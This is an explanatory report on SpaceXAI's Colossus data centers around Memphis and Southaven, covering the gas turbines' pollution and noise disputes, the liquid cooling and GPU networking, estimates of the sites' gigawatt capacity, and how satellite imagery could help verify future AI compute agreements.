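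Researchers have good evidence that nitrogen dioxide, ozone and fine particles can harm people's health. The NAACP cites a federal court in Missouri, which found that there is no safe level of exposure to fine particles and that any increase slightly raises the risk of death. If the court is right, the turbines add to the health risk even if the air stays within legal limits. To estimate how many people the turbines harmed, researchers would need to know how much pollution reached people's homes, and for how long.

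The company says that air monitoring and expert modeling show the turbines have not caused violations of air quality standards and will not. This doesn't contradict the NAACP's emissions estimates, because a plant can release a lot of pollution without pushing the region's air over a legal limit. Whether the company needed a permit depends on how much the plant could emit, not on the quality of the surrounding air. The monitoring and modeling are more relevant to the injunction, for which the NAACP has to show harm.

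The two sides disagree about whether the region's air meets federal standards. The company says regulators have formally designated the area as meeting the standards for ozone, nitrogen dioxide and fine particles. The Southern Environmental Law Center says the area already fails the ozone standard. Both may be right, because a formal designation can remain in place after pollution readings get worse. According to *Primary documents*, the law center asked the EPA in June 2025 to change the ozone designation because four of the region's five monitors were above the limit. The first turbines had not yet arrived in Southaven, so the turbines there cannot have caused those readings.

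Residents also cite a University of Tennessee study that linked earlier turbine use to more air pollution around Memphis, according to Particle.news' *Mississippi Regulators Approve xAI’s 41-Turbine Gas Plant for Southaven Data Hubs*. The summary gives no measurements and doesn't identify which turbines the researchers studied, so it is weak evidence about Southaven.

### Noise

In *SpaceXAI’s Colossus data center is fueling a massive backlash*, Gaffney compares the plant's noise to "a plane taking off and never leaving" and writes that a $7 million sound wall does little to muffle it. Taylor Logsdon, who lives nearby with her husband and children, told Gaffney that the noise keeps the children awake at night. These are personal accounts, not sound measurements, but they agree with the complaints of constant humming that Our Tupelo reported.

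Residents sued xAI and SpaceX over the plant's noise in June 2026 in a proposed class action, asking to represent a larger group. They say the plant has reduced their home values and quality of life, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant’s ‘Intrusive’ Noises*. In July, the companies asked the court to dismiss several of the claims, saying the claims rest on "flawed legal theories," according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are ‘Flawed’*.

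The companies also argued that these claims don't justify discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over documents and answer questions. Discovery could show whether the company measured the noise, what it expected before it installed the turbines and why it chose that sound wall. Residents would find it hard to get this information any other way.

In September, SpaceXAI offered to buy nearby homes on condition that the owners not join a lawsuit over the noise, which could reduce the number of plaintiffs. Some residents may prefer a guaranteed payment to years in court, but others may find it hard to leave even with an offer. Logsdon bought her house for $79,000 about 11 years ago, and her family pays about $500 a month for its mortgage on a landscaper's wage of $21 an hour. Even if they sold the house at the current market price, they would probably pay much more each month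 for a similar one elsewhere.

Removing the temporary turbines may not solve the problem, because the company is replacing them with 41 permanent ones on the same site. Winning the Clean Air Act case wouldn't solve it either, since that case is about pollution.

### Stormwater and the proposed Memphis moratorium

SpaceXAI also faces allegations of stormwater violations, with possible penalties of up to $6.1 million. Builders who clear large sites generally need a permit that requires them to stop rain from washing soil and pollutants into streams. Mississippi allows penalties of up to $25,000 a day for each violation, so $6.1 million is the maximum for a single violation lasting 244 days. Regulators often settle for less, particularly if a company repairs the damage.

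In Memphis, the dispute over data centers led to a proposed moratorium on new ones. A moratorium would give the city time to write rules on noise, power and location before more companies apply. It would not stop SpaceXAI's construction in Mississippi. Its effect on the company's Memphis sites would depend on whether the city counted expanding an existing complex as building a new data center.

A moratorium on new data centers in Memphis also wouldn't affect the Southaven turbines, because the city has no authority over a power plant a short distance across the state line. The turbines' exhaust can still drift over Memphis, and residents on the Tennessee side who object to the pollution have to rely on Mississippi's regulators, the EPA or a federal court.

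## Cooling, chips and networking in the converted warehouse

Musk plans to put 220,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs in MACROHARDRR. At about 2,280 watts of IT power each, they would turn some 500 megawatts of electricity into heat, or more than 600 watts per square foot of the old warehouse. Fans alone can't remove that much heat from such tightly packed machines, so SpaceXAI cools the chips with liquid and releases the heat outdoors.

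### From the chip to the outside air

In a liquid-cooled computer, pumps push a coolant, usually water with additives, through hollow metal plates pressed against the chips. The warm coolant flows to a heat exchanger and transfers its heat to a separate loop of water, which carries the heat outside. Keeping the two loops apart stops dirt in the building's pipes from clogging the narrow channels in the plates. Fans still cool some parts, such as power supplies.

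SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) mentions "advanced liquid cooling" but gives few details. Most of what outsiders know about cooling at Colossus 2 comes from satellite images of the outdoor equipment.

The first Colossus 2 building started with air-cooled chillers, which work like very large air conditioners and use compressors to make water colder than the outside air. In September 2025 it had 121 chillers, each able to support about 1.7 megawatts of computers.

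According to Epoch AI, by January 2026 the company had almost finished an array of dry coolers beside the building and was building two more. A dry cooler works like a car radiator, with fans that blow outside air across pipes of warm water. By April the first array was running, and work was starting on one for Building 2, which may be MACROHARDRR.

Epoch AI also calls these arrays "air-cooled condensers." A condenser is the outdoor half of a refrigeration system, so it would work with compressors and use much more electricity than a dry cooler, though both look like rows of fans from above.

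A dry cooler can't make water colder than the air around it, but Nvidia's liquid-cooled racks can take water as warm as about 104 degrees Fahrenheit. On a 95-degree afternoon in Memphis, a dry cooler can deliver water at roughly 105 degrees, which is about the racks' limit. xAI therefore still needs chillers for the hottest hours and for air-cooled equipment.

### What cooling costs in electricity and water

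The table gives typical engineering values, not measurements from Colossus 2. It includes evaporative cooling towers, which many data centers use, for comparison.

| Method | Electricity to remove 100 megawatts of heat | Water evaporated per day |
|---|---|---|
| Air-cooled chiller | 20–33 megawatts | None |
| Dry cooler | 2–4 megawatts | None |
| Evaporative cooling tower | 1–3 megawatts | About 950,000 gallons |

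The water figure follows from the energy it takes to evaporate water, about 2.4 megajoules per kilogram:

- 100 megawatts ÷ 2.4 megajoules per kilogram = about 42 kilograms per second
- 42 kilograms × 86,400 seconds = about 3.6 million kilograms a day, or 950,000 gallons

Dry coolers use much less power than chillers, a large advantage for a company that generates its own. Removing 500 megawatts of heat from MACROHARDRR would take about 125 megawatts of electricity with typical chillers but about 15 with dry coolers. The 110 megawatts saved could run another 48,000 GPUs.

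### Water use and the unfinished recycling plant

In 2024, Memphis's utility expected Colossus 1 to need a million gallons of water a day and 150 megawatts of electricity at full capacity (Michigan Public, 2024). Evaporating that much water each day would remove about 105 megawatts of heat, so the utility probably expected evaporation to do most of the cooling.

According to the utility, the company has since asked for up to 3.7 million gallons of water a day for Colossus 1 and the first Colossus 2 site combined (Wittenberg and Willson, 2026, *XAI sidelines major water reuse project as IPO looms*). This is a maximum and doesn't show how much either site uses. Evaporating all of it would remove less than 400 megawatts of heat. The two complexes had almost 1,300 megawatts of IT power by mid-June, so most of their heat must leave without evaporating water. That fits the chillers and dry coolers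 in the satellite images.

MACROHARDRR will also use municipal drinking water, but no figure is available for how much. All these data centers draw their water from the Memphis Sand Aquifer, Memphis's only source of drinking water. A layer of clay protects the aquifer from polluted groundwater above it, but a 2023 study by the University of Memphis and the utility found six gaps in the clay and 36 suspected ones. Pumping near a gap can draw the polluted water down into the aquifer. Daniel Larsen, an earth scientist at the university, told Wittenberg and Willson that it would be "much more desirable" to cool the computers with lower-quality water.

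xAI had promised to build a plant for this purpose next to Colossus 1. The plant would take up to 13.5 million gallons a day of treated sewage from a city wastewater plant, which now discharges it into the Mississippi River, and clean it further for industrial use. A permit fact sheet from the State of Tennessee (2025) lists three customers, including xAI and the TVA, which runs a gas power plant nearby.

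Construction of the plant began in October 2025 and stopped in April 2026. Musk wrote that the company had to finish its second data center first. Cost may also have been a reason. The utility's chief executive, Doug McGowen, said his staff had told xAI from the start that the plant would probably cost $200 million, while xAI was "optimistic" that it could build one for $80 million.

The city couldn't force the company to continue. Under the land deal, the city could buy back the site only if construction had not begun, and by then the company had spent tens of millions of dollars there. The company later promised Mayor Paul Young that it would resume work by the first quarter of 2027, according to Wastewater Digest's *xAI commits to restarting Memphis wastewater recycling project in 2027*. It first needs a new design team because the original engineers have left.

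As currently planned, the plant would not supply any of the Colossus 2 buildings. It would still help protect the aquifer they draw on, because Colossus 1 and the TVA could stop using drinking water for cooling.

### Inside a GB300 rack

Nvidia designed the GB300 to work as a whole rack, which it calls the GB300 NVL72. The rack holds 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs and two CPUs, for a total of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Nine more trays hold switches that connect every GPU to every other through copper cables. Each GPU can send data to the others in its rack at 900 gigabytes per second and receive it at the same speed. This makes it practical to divide one large AI model among all 72 GPUs.

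At 2,000 watts per GPU, a rack draws about 144 kilowatts, more than ten times as much as a typical server rack. MACROHARDRR would need about 3,060 of these racks for its 220,000 GPUs.

The older GB200 rack has the same layout, but each GPU has about a third less memory and usually a network connection half as fast. Epoch AI counts both chips as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so its count doesn't reflect these differences.

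Data leaves the rack through a separate network. Each GB300 GPU has its own connection that carries 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second in each direction, a ninth of the speed available inside the rack. A network adapter can copy data from the memory of one GPU to that of another in a different rack without involving the CPUs.

### Why training needs more fiber than inference

On October 31, 2026, Musk said that MACROHARDRR, Minihard and Gun Range would each have 220,000 GB300s for training. He said Spam would have about 200,000 for inference, with less than half as much optical fiber.

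Training needs the extra fiber because the GPUs have to combine their results after every step. A GB300 rack has about 20 terabytes of GPU memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the data needed to update it. Each rack can therefore train its own copy of the model on different text.

After each step, every rack has a list of proposed changes to the trillion numbers, and all the racks must average their lists before they go on. At two bytes per number, the list takes up 2 terabytes, or about 28 gigabytes for each of the 72 GPUs. The standard method of averaging requires each GPU to send about twice its share:

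- 2 × 28 gigabytes = 56 gigabytes
- 56 gigabytes ÷ 100 gigabytes per second = 0.56 seconds

With a network a tenth as fast, the exchange would take 5.6 seconds. Engineers can shorten the wait by sending the first results while the GPUs are still calculating the rest. But if a step takes only a few seconds, the GPUs would still spend much of their time waiting.

For inference, a finished model of this size takes up a terabyte or two and fits easily in one rack. That rack can answer a user's question on its own, and the question and answer are usually only a few kilobytes of text. Some inference systems move data between racks, for example when one group of GPUs processes long prompts and another generates the answers, but 200,000 GPUs never have to wait for one another.

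The saving in fiber is large because a big training network has several layers of switches. A typical switch at this speed has 64 ports, so one switch can't connect 220,000 GPUs. For every GPU to communicate with any other at full speed, each layer needs about as many links as there are GPUs. At Spam, the company could leave out much of the upper layers.

Training also works best when all the chips are alike, because the fastest GPUs have to wait for the slowest. Wccftech's *SpaceX Rented Out Colossus 1 Over Its Mish-Mash Of GPUs* gives Colossus 1's mix of GPUs as a reason it is less attractive for training Grok. The three training buildings in Musk's October plan would avoid the problem by using only GB300s.

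### Chip counts by building

ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by Datacenter Dynamics, gives the planned number of GPUs for the first three buildings and a combined figure of about 420,000 for Gun Range and Spam. The table also includes Musk's split of that combined figure between the two. The installed total is Epoch AI's estimate of 1,475,000 H100-equivalents divided by 2.53, the ratio implied by its figure of 278,000 H100-equivalents for 110,000 GPUs.

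| Building | Planned GPUs | Planned use | Installed by end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macrohard building | 330,000 | Training | Probably at least 220,000 |
| MACROHARDRR | 220,000 | Training | No separate count |
| Minihard | 220,000 | Training | No separate count |
| Gun Range | 220,000 | Training | No separate count |
| Spam | About 200,000 | Inference | No separate count |
| Total | About 1,190,000 | — | About 580,000 (estimate) |

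The figure for the Macrohard building consists of the first 110,000 GB200s and the first 110,000 GB300s. SpaceX doesn't say which building holds the GB300s, but work on Building 2's cooling array was only beginning when they came online.

If the company filled the buildings in order, the other 360,000 GPUs would have taken up the rest of the Macrohard building and then MACROHARDRR, with about 30,000 left for Minihard. But local reporting still listed MACROHARDRR as under construction in September, so some of the chips may have gone into other buildings first.

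The totals quoted in the press differ mainly because they cover different buildings:

- Macrohard building and MACROHARDRR: 330,000 + 220,000 = 550,000
- With Minihard, Gun Range and Spam: 550,000 + 640,000 = about 1.2 million
- With about 230,000 in Colossus 1: about 1.42 million

In June 2026, Wccftech wrote that Colossus 2 already had more than 550,000 GPUs. Epoch AI's estimate for that month works out to about 440,000, so 550,000 was probably a planned figure. Musk had used it in July 2025, when he wrote that the "first batch" of 550,000 would start coming online within weeks.

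Musk forecast that Colossus 2 would have 1.2 million GPUs at the end of 2026. The highest total, 1.44 million, comes from Morales, who reported in September that SpaceXAI would add 660,000 GPUs during the year. That implies about 780,000 before the addition, which matches 550,000 at Colossus 2 and 230,000 at Colossus 1. The new GPUs would fill three buildings with 220,000 each. Musk later gave about 200,000 for Spam, which accounts for the difference between the totals of 1.42 and 1.44 million. The Russian technology site iXBT placed all 660,000 in Minihard, three times the number later reported for that building.

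Colossus 1 also has more than one published GPU count. xAI lists "over 220,000" on its website, while Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues counted roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s and about 30,000 GB200s.

The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs* adds up the chips in SpaceX's filings to get about 540,000. This total is close to the 550,000 figure but covers a different set of chips. It includes the first 100,000 GPUs at Colossus 1, leaves out the ones xAI added there later, and counts 220,000 GB300s that SpaceX had not yet brought online when it filed.

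To meet Musk's year-end forecast, SpaceX would have to bring chips online much faster than it has before. SpaceX says it brought the first 110,000 GB300s online in 64 days, about 1,700 a day. Going from Epoch AI's estimate of 580,000 installed chips to 1.19 million during December would take almost 20,000 a day. Even if the number already installed is 1.4 times that estimate, the company would need about 12,000 a day.

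### Connecting buildings in two states

The first Colossus 2 building and MACROHARDRR are on opposite sides of the state line but only 0.38 miles apart, a distance that light in a fiber covers in about 3 millionths of a second. Light would cover the 8 miles to Colossus 1 in about 65 millionths of a second. Both delays are negligible compared with a training step, which can last seconds.

The main technical question is how much data has to pass between the buildings. Giving each GPU in MACROHARDRR its own full-speed link to Tennessee would take 220,000 links, but a well-designed training run needs far fewer. The GPUs in each building can average their lists of changes first, so that only one combined list has to travel in each direction. For the trillion-parameter model, that is 2 terabytes:

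- 2 terabytes × 8 bits per byte = 16 terabits
- 16 terabits ÷ 0.8 terabits per second per link = 20 links to send it in one second

The company would want more links than that for speed and as spares, but it could easily lay enough fiber over such a short distance. This method works only if each building holds complete copies of the model, because dividing a single copy between the buildings would require much more communication.

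Breakdowns are a harder problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per GPU, a run on 440,000 GPUs would be interrupted about every seven minutes. The software has to replace failed machines without stopping all the others, or the run would make little progress.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across buildings. In this stage of training, a model attempts many tasks and learns from the results. Most of the GPUs can generate these attempts independently, which is a form of inference, while a smaller group updates the model and periodically sends them a new copy. A company could therefore use several buildings for one training run and do all the tightly synchronized work in one of them.

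### What SpaceX means by "coherent"

In the S-1, SpaceX describes the Colossus 2 data centers as "part of our coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster." The glossary defines an AI training cluster as an integrated system for training and running AI models, but it doesn't define "coherent."

Computer engineers call processors coherent when they share a consistent view of the same memory. A GB300's CPU and GPUs are connected this way, but such a connection can't extend across a complex of buildings. SpaceX probably means something closer to what Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues meant when they called Colossus 1 the largest "single-coherent cluster" in operation in September 2025. They contrasted it with Google's practice of training across several data centers, which suggests they meant one network on one site.

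It isn't clear which machines SpaceX includes in the "coherent", "gigawatt-scale" cluster. The first two clusters at Colossus 2 had 430 megawatts of compute power, and SpaceX gives a figure of about 1 gigawatt only for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 together. If the cluster includes Colossus 1, "coherent" can't mean that all the GPUs work on one model, because Anthropic had agreed in May to rent all of Colossus 1. But under the glossary's definition, a facility is also gigawatt-scale if it is designed to be able to generate about a gigawatt, so Colossus 2 could qualify through the Southaven turbines alone.

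SpaceX's statements about Grok don't show that one training run has spanned several buildings. The original S-1 from May, which Willison (2026) quotes, describes Grok 5 as "currently being trained at COLOSSUS II," without naming a building. The 220,000 GPUs that SpaceX described as online at Colossus II were probably all in the Macrohard building, so the run could have taken place entirely in Tennessee.

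The complex also runs several jobs at once. Cursor, a maker of AI coding software that SpaceX later agreed to buy, used Colossus 2 for reinforcement learning on its own model, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. Basenor's *SpaceX Builds Custom AI Training Stack for 220,000 GPUs* reports seven training jobs running in parallel, but Basenor is a vendor's blog and weak evidence for the exact number. The same network can support both separate jobs and a run across buildings, so the current use doesn't rule out such a run later.

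The number of GPUs in a single run could show whether it spans more than one building. The largest building is supposed to hold 330,000, so a run that used more would need at least two.

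## Checking the claim of almost 2 gigawatts

Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI had about 1.6 gigawatts of IT power around Memphis by the end of November 2026. That falls short of the "almost 2 gigawatts" Musk announced in January if he was counting only the computers. If he meant everything the data centers can draw, including cooling, the company had probably reached 2 gigawatts by then.

Musk and the state worded the claim differently in the same press release. The Office of Governor Tate Reeves said the Southaven data center would increase "the company's computing power to nearly 2 gigawatts" when completed. Musk said, "MACROHARDRR pushes our Colossus training compute to ~2GW."

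The state's wording covers every computer the company owns, while Musk's covers only those used for training. This distinction hardly mattered in January, but Anthropic has since rented all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, so counting only the machines that train Grok would now give a much lower figure. Neither statement gave a date for reaching 2 gigawatts; February 2026 was only the planned start of operations. Neither can refer to MACROHARDRR alone, because the 220,000 GPUs planned for it need only about 440 megawatts of server power.

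### What 2 gigawatts could mean

The S-1's figures work out to 2 kilowatts for each GB300 and its share of the server, so 2 gigawatts of server power means a million GPUs. The number is lower if the 2 gigawatts also has to cover other equipment:

| 2 gigawatts of... | Power per GPU | Number of GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| GPU server power | 2.00 kilowatts | 1,000,000 |
| IT power | 2.28 kilowatts | About 877,000 |
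| Facility power, with 20 percent overhead | 2.74 kilowatts | About 731,000 |
| Facility power, with 40 percent overhead | 3.19 kilowatts | About 627,000 |

Facility power fits xAI's plans at the time best. In January 2026 the company was advertising 550,000 GPUs for Colossus 2. If all but the first 110,000 were GB300s, the two complexes together would need:

- 210 megawatts + 880 megawatts = 1,090 megawatts of server power at Colossus 2
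- 1,090 megawatts × 1.14 = about 1,243 megawatts of IT power
- 1,243 megawatts + 340 megawatts at Colossus 1 = 1,583 megawatts
- 1,583 megawatts × 1.2 to 1.4 = about 1,900 to 2,220 megawatts of facility power

Musk's next announcement supports the same conclusion. Later in January he wrote that Colossus 2 would reach 1.5 gigawatts in April. Colossus 1 has a facility power of 0.4 to 0.5 gigawatts, so the total would have been 1.9 to 2 gigawatts.

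### How Epoch AI estimates capacity

Colossus 2 was easy to find because Musk writes about it so often. To measure a site, Epoch AI buys existing high-resolution satellite images or orders new ones. It also uses free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites. These are taken frequently but are only sharp enough to show cleared land and new roofs. High-resolution images are much rarer. In August 2026, Epoch AI listed five for Colossus 2, the latest from June 23.

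Analysts then identify the type of cooling equipment, count the units, and measure their fans and the space they take up. Epoch AI has compared these features with manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of products, which lets it estimate how much heat a unit can remove. The formula is:

- IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The last term is needed because the cooling system also removes heat from lights and power supplies.

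SemiAnalysis used the same approach at the first Colossus 2 building. In *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter*, published in September 2025, it counted 119 chillers in an image from August 22 and estimated that they could remove about 200 megawatts of heat, enough for roughly 110,000 GB200s. Eight months later, the S-1 listed the first cluster at about 110,000 GB200s with 210 megawatts of compute power. The match is close, although SemiAnalysis also follows the chip supply chain and may have known how many GPUs to expect.

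If a company has disclosed its chips, Epoch AI can calculate IT power from the number of chips, which is more reliable than counting fans. Otherwise, it infers the chip type from estimates of who owns which chips, assuming chips go into service about three months after they are sold.

Air permits are another source, since they usually list a site's generators and their capacity, and the applications may include building plans. The temporary turbines in Southaven had no such permit, so analysts had to count them from above.

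Epoch AI compares the results of these methods where it can. For Colossus 2 in June 2026, it had three figures for IT power:

- About 946 megawatts, from the chips and compute power in the S-1
- About 850 megawatts, from the cooling equipment
- About 900 megawatts, from the turbines

The three figures agree well, but some are more direct evidence of what was installed than others. Epoch AI published the highest, which includes 220,000 GPUs that SpaceX had described in May as its "next phase of expansion." The images showed that the site had roughly enough cooling and power for those GPUs, but could not show whether they had arrived.

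### How large the errors may be

The same cooling unit can remove very different amounts of heat depending on how fast its fans run, so in theory the true capacity could be twice or half what Epoch AI calculates. Its actual errors have been much smaller. At two sites where it later learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exactly right. At others, they were between 77 and 118 percent of a figure from another source, such as a chip count. However, Epoch AI adjusted its model to fit some of these figures, so they aren't a fully independent test.

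Misidentifying equipment can cause a larger error. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

Changes to the equipment can be misleading too. In September 2025, Epoch AI lowered its figure for Colossus 1 from 340 to 268 megawatts because xAI had removed some chillers while it was still building cooling towers. It raised the figure again in November. The images could not show whether xAI had switched off any GPUs in the meantime. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1 in May 2026, it gave the capacity as more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 GPUs, which supports the 340-megawatt figure.

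Epoch AI's usual margin of error, a factor of 1.4 either way, gives a range of 890 to 1,744 megawatts for Colossus 2 at the end of November. Colossus 2 would need 1,660 megawatts of IT power to bring the two complexes to 2 gigawatts, which is inside the range. But 1,660 megawatts of computers would need at least 1,990 megawatts of electricity, and the Southaven turbines could produce at most about 1,890 in November. So the company had probably not reached 2 gigawatts of IT power before Colossus 2 was connected to the grid.

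### The gigawatt that Musk announced in January 2026

Ten days after the Southaven announcement, Musk wrote on X that Colossus 2 was already operating as the world's first gigawatt training cluster and would grow to 1.5 gigawatts in April, according to Teslarati. The Ukrainian news site Komersant covered the post on January 18 in *Musk’s company is the first in the world*.

Epoch AI contradicted Musk on January 19, writing that Colossus 2 was running but would probably not reach a gigawatt until May. The site had too little cooling to run 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs (the generation that includes the GB200 and GB300) at full power, "even in winter conditions," when cooling equipment can release more heat into the air. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* gave the cooling capacity as 350 megawatts. The 550,000 GPUs would have needed about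 three and a half times as much. The article concluded that Musk's announcement "may have been premature, to put it mildly."

The power supply led to the same conclusion. In late 2025 the turbines in Southaven could generate 495 megawatts, according to Cleanview, and Colossus 2 had almost no other source of electricity. Even if xAI had installed a gigawatt of computers, it could not have run them all.

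SpaceX came closest to replying in its S-1 that May, which put the first two clusters at a total of 430 megawatts and described the next 400 as a future expansion. Musk may have been describing what the site was designed for, but he was wrong to write that the gigawatt cluster was already operational.

Colossus 2 probably reached a gigawatt of facility power in May or June 2026. Epoch AI uses facility power, which includes overhead as well as IT power, for its "1 GW threshold." On April 6, Colossus 2 had 490 megawatts of IT power, or at most about 690 megawatts with overhead. By June 15, it had 946 megawatts of IT power, or at least 1,135 megawatts with overhead. Epoch AI's forecast of May was about right, and Musk's announcement was four or five months early. Colossus 2 passed a gigawatt of IT power alone sometime between mid-June and the end of November.

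### When the two complexes reached 2 gigawatts

The table combines Epoch AI's estimates for both complexes. The last column adds 20 to 40 percent for cooling and other overhead.

| Date | IT power of Colossus 2 | IT power of Colossus 1 | Total IT power | Total facility power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 19, 2025 | 239 MW | 268 MW | 507 MW | 610–710 MW |
| January 13, 2026 | 239 MW | 340 MW | 579 MW | 690–810 MW |
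| April 6, 2026 | 490 MW | 340 MW | 830 MW | 1,000–1,160 MW |
| June 15, 2026 | 946 MW | 340 MW | 1,286 MW | 1,540–1,800 MW |
| End of November 2026 | 1,246 MW | 340 MW | 1,586 MW | 1,900–2,220 MW |

The increase in the last row probably didn't all happen in November. On November 6, Epoch AI still listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, behind a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon runs for Anthropic. Epoch AI had raised the figure to 1,246 megawatts by the end of the month, but SpaceXAI could have added the computers at any time since the June images.

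With that caution, these are the dates for each way of counting:

| What is counted | Amount at the end of November 2026 | When it passed 2 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Turbines and grid connections for both complexes | Up to about 2,390 MW, without the new TVA link | Between mid-May and July 2026 |
| Facility power of both complexes | 1,900–2,220 MW | Probably by the end of November 2026 |
| IT power of both complexes | 1,586 MW | Not yet |
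| GPU server power of both complexes | About 1,390 MW | Not yet |
| IT power of Colossus 2 alone | 1,246 MW | Not yet |

The first row includes 198 megawatts of turbines and a 300-megawatt grid connection at Colossus 1.

The second row best fits what Musk seems to have meant. To reach 2 gigawatts of facility power, the overhead must be at least 26 percent. Epoch AI usually assumes 40 percent for a company like SpaceXAI, but the efficient dry coolers at Colossus 2 could bring the overhead below 26 percent. The claim had therefore probably come true by late November, more than ten months after Musk made it.

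Actual consumption is lower still. Epoch AI considers 60 to 80 percent of capacity typical, and at that level the two complexes together would use between 1.1 and 1.8 gigawatts on average, even with all the cooling included.

### Forecasts for early 2027

In August 2026, Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would have 1,531 megawatts of IT power by late February 2027. It expected the company to finish Building 3, which is probably Minihard, and add three more arrays of dry coolers. These and the cooling equipment already under construction would bring total cooling capacity to about 1,390 megawatts, and mobile coolers could make up the difference. Epoch AI later raised its projection to 1,776 megawatts by March 2027. Colossus 1 would bring the total to 2,116 megawatts, so the company would pass 2 gigawatts of IT power about fourteen months after the announcement in Southaven.

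Musk expects it much sooner. On December 6, 2026, the Chinese technology site TMTPost reported in *马斯克：Colossus 2数据中心IT电力容量将在约30天内翻倍* that he had forecast that Colossus 2's IT power would double in about 30 days. Doubling from 1,246 megawatts would bring it to about 2.5 gigawatts in early January 2027. This forecast is easier to check than the one from January 2026 because it specifies IT power and has a deadline.

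It would require a much faster pace than anything in Epoch AI's timeline so far:

- April 6 to June 15, 2026: 456 megawatts in 70 days = 6.5 megawatts a day
- Musk's forecast: 1,246 megawatts in 30 days = about 42 megawatts a day

Even SemiAnalysis, which is optimistic about SpaceX's plans, describes a slower expansion. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that Colossus 2 is adding nearly 2 gigawatts in just under a year, or 5 to 6 megawatts a day.

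Capacity could jump suddenly, though, which an average would not show. If thousands of racks are already installed and lack only power, the new TVA link could bring many of them online at once. Several buildings may also be ready at about the same time. Knuhtsen and colleagues put construction at about five months for Minihard and four for Gun Range. Epoch AI normally allows 150 days just to get from a finished roof to the first working computers, so its projections may be too cautious for a company that builds this fast.

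Electricity is a more definite limit. With 20 percent overhead, 2,492 megawatts of computers would need about 2,990 megawatts. The turbines could supply at most 1,890 and the TVA link perhaps 950, for a total of 2,840, which is slightly too little even if no turbine breaks down. The figure for the link comes only from Musk. Voltgrid News pointed out that TVA had not stated the link's capacity when Musk announced it.

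Musk's record is another reason for doubt. In January he promised 1.5 gigawatts at Colossus 2 by April, but in mid-June the complex was still below that level, even counting facility power. It may not have reached it until November. If the doubling were also seven months late, it would come in August 2027. Epoch AI's projection of March is the better guide, although the company could well finish sooner.

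### What such checks could do for AI agreements

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* proposes satellite images as one of several ways governments could check each other's compliance with any future agreement to limit the computing power used for AI. The paper, whose author also worked on Epoch AI's database, points to the International Atomic Energy Agency, where a team analyzes satellite images to help verify that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons.

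Images are best at showing whether construction is as far along as a company or government claims. The report gives an example from Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. On April 21, 2025, the company Khazna announced that the steel structures of a new data center there were complete. An image from April 3 showed that builders had not finished the foundations, and the steel was still nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures," but it also moved the opening from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026.

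They are less useful for enforcing a precise limit. Epoch AI's method gave a range of roughly 200 to 500 megawatts for Colossus 1, whose published capacity was 300 megawatts. That is accurate enough to tell a 300-megawatt data center from a gigawatt one. But if a treaty limited each site to 1 gigawatt and inspectors estimated one at 1.2 gigawatts, they couldn't be confident that it broke the limit.

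Finding every site would also be difficult. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the sites it tracks are in the United States. Small data centers are easy to miss, and some of Amazon's buildings hold tens of thousands of AI chips without any obvious cooling equipment outside. These owners had no treaty to evade, but a government that wanted to hide a data center could put the cooling indoors or divide the computers among ordinary-looking buildings. Epoch AI's error rates may therefore be too low for that situation.

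Images can't show what the chips are calculating, which is their greatest limitation. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that even the number and type of chips are hard to determine from above. Outsiders know that Anthropic and Cursor use some of the machines at Colossus 2 because the companies disclosed it; the building would look the same if all the GPUs were training Grok.

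A limit on the size of training runs would be especially hard to check this way. Suppose an agreement banned runs of more than 10^27 operations, a number chosen only for illustration. Colossus 2 has about 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, each capable of about 2 × 10^15 operations per second. If a training run achieved 40 percent of that peak:

- 1,475,000 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.4 = about 1.2 × 10^21 operations per second
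- 10^27 ÷ (1.2 × 10^21) = about 850,000 seconds, or 10 days

A company could start and finish the forbidden run between two high-resolution images, with no new construction for analysts to notice.

Thermal images could help show whether a data center is running. The HotSat-2 satellite, launched in March 2026, can measure heat at a resolution of up to 3.5 meters, which may be enough to distinguish working cooling equipment from idle units. But training and inference both produce heat, so the images would not show inspectors which was happening.

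Outsiders learned the most about Colossus 2 when SpaceX had to disclose its chips and megawatts to investors and Epoch AI could compare those figures with the cooling equipment and turbines at the site. An agreement could work similarly, with governments declaring the chips and power at each large site and inspectors checking those declarations against images of the visible equipment. To verify what the chips were used for, inspectors would need access to the buildings or to records from the computers.

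## Training Grok and the contest with OpenAI and Anthropic

Nobody has publicly linked the training of any Grok model to MACROHARDRR. SpaceX's S-1 places only Grok 5 at Colossus 2, where it was in training in May 2026. It had not been released by early December. Meanwhile, SpaceXAI released three smaller models, which brought it almost level with OpenAI and Anthropic in August. By November its best model had fallen well behind theirs and Google's, even though Colossus 2 was by then the largest known AI data center.

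### Which models came from which site

xAI trained Grok 3, released in February 2025, and Grok 4, released that July, at Colossus 1. Colossus 2 had no working chips until October 2025, so it can't have contributed to either.

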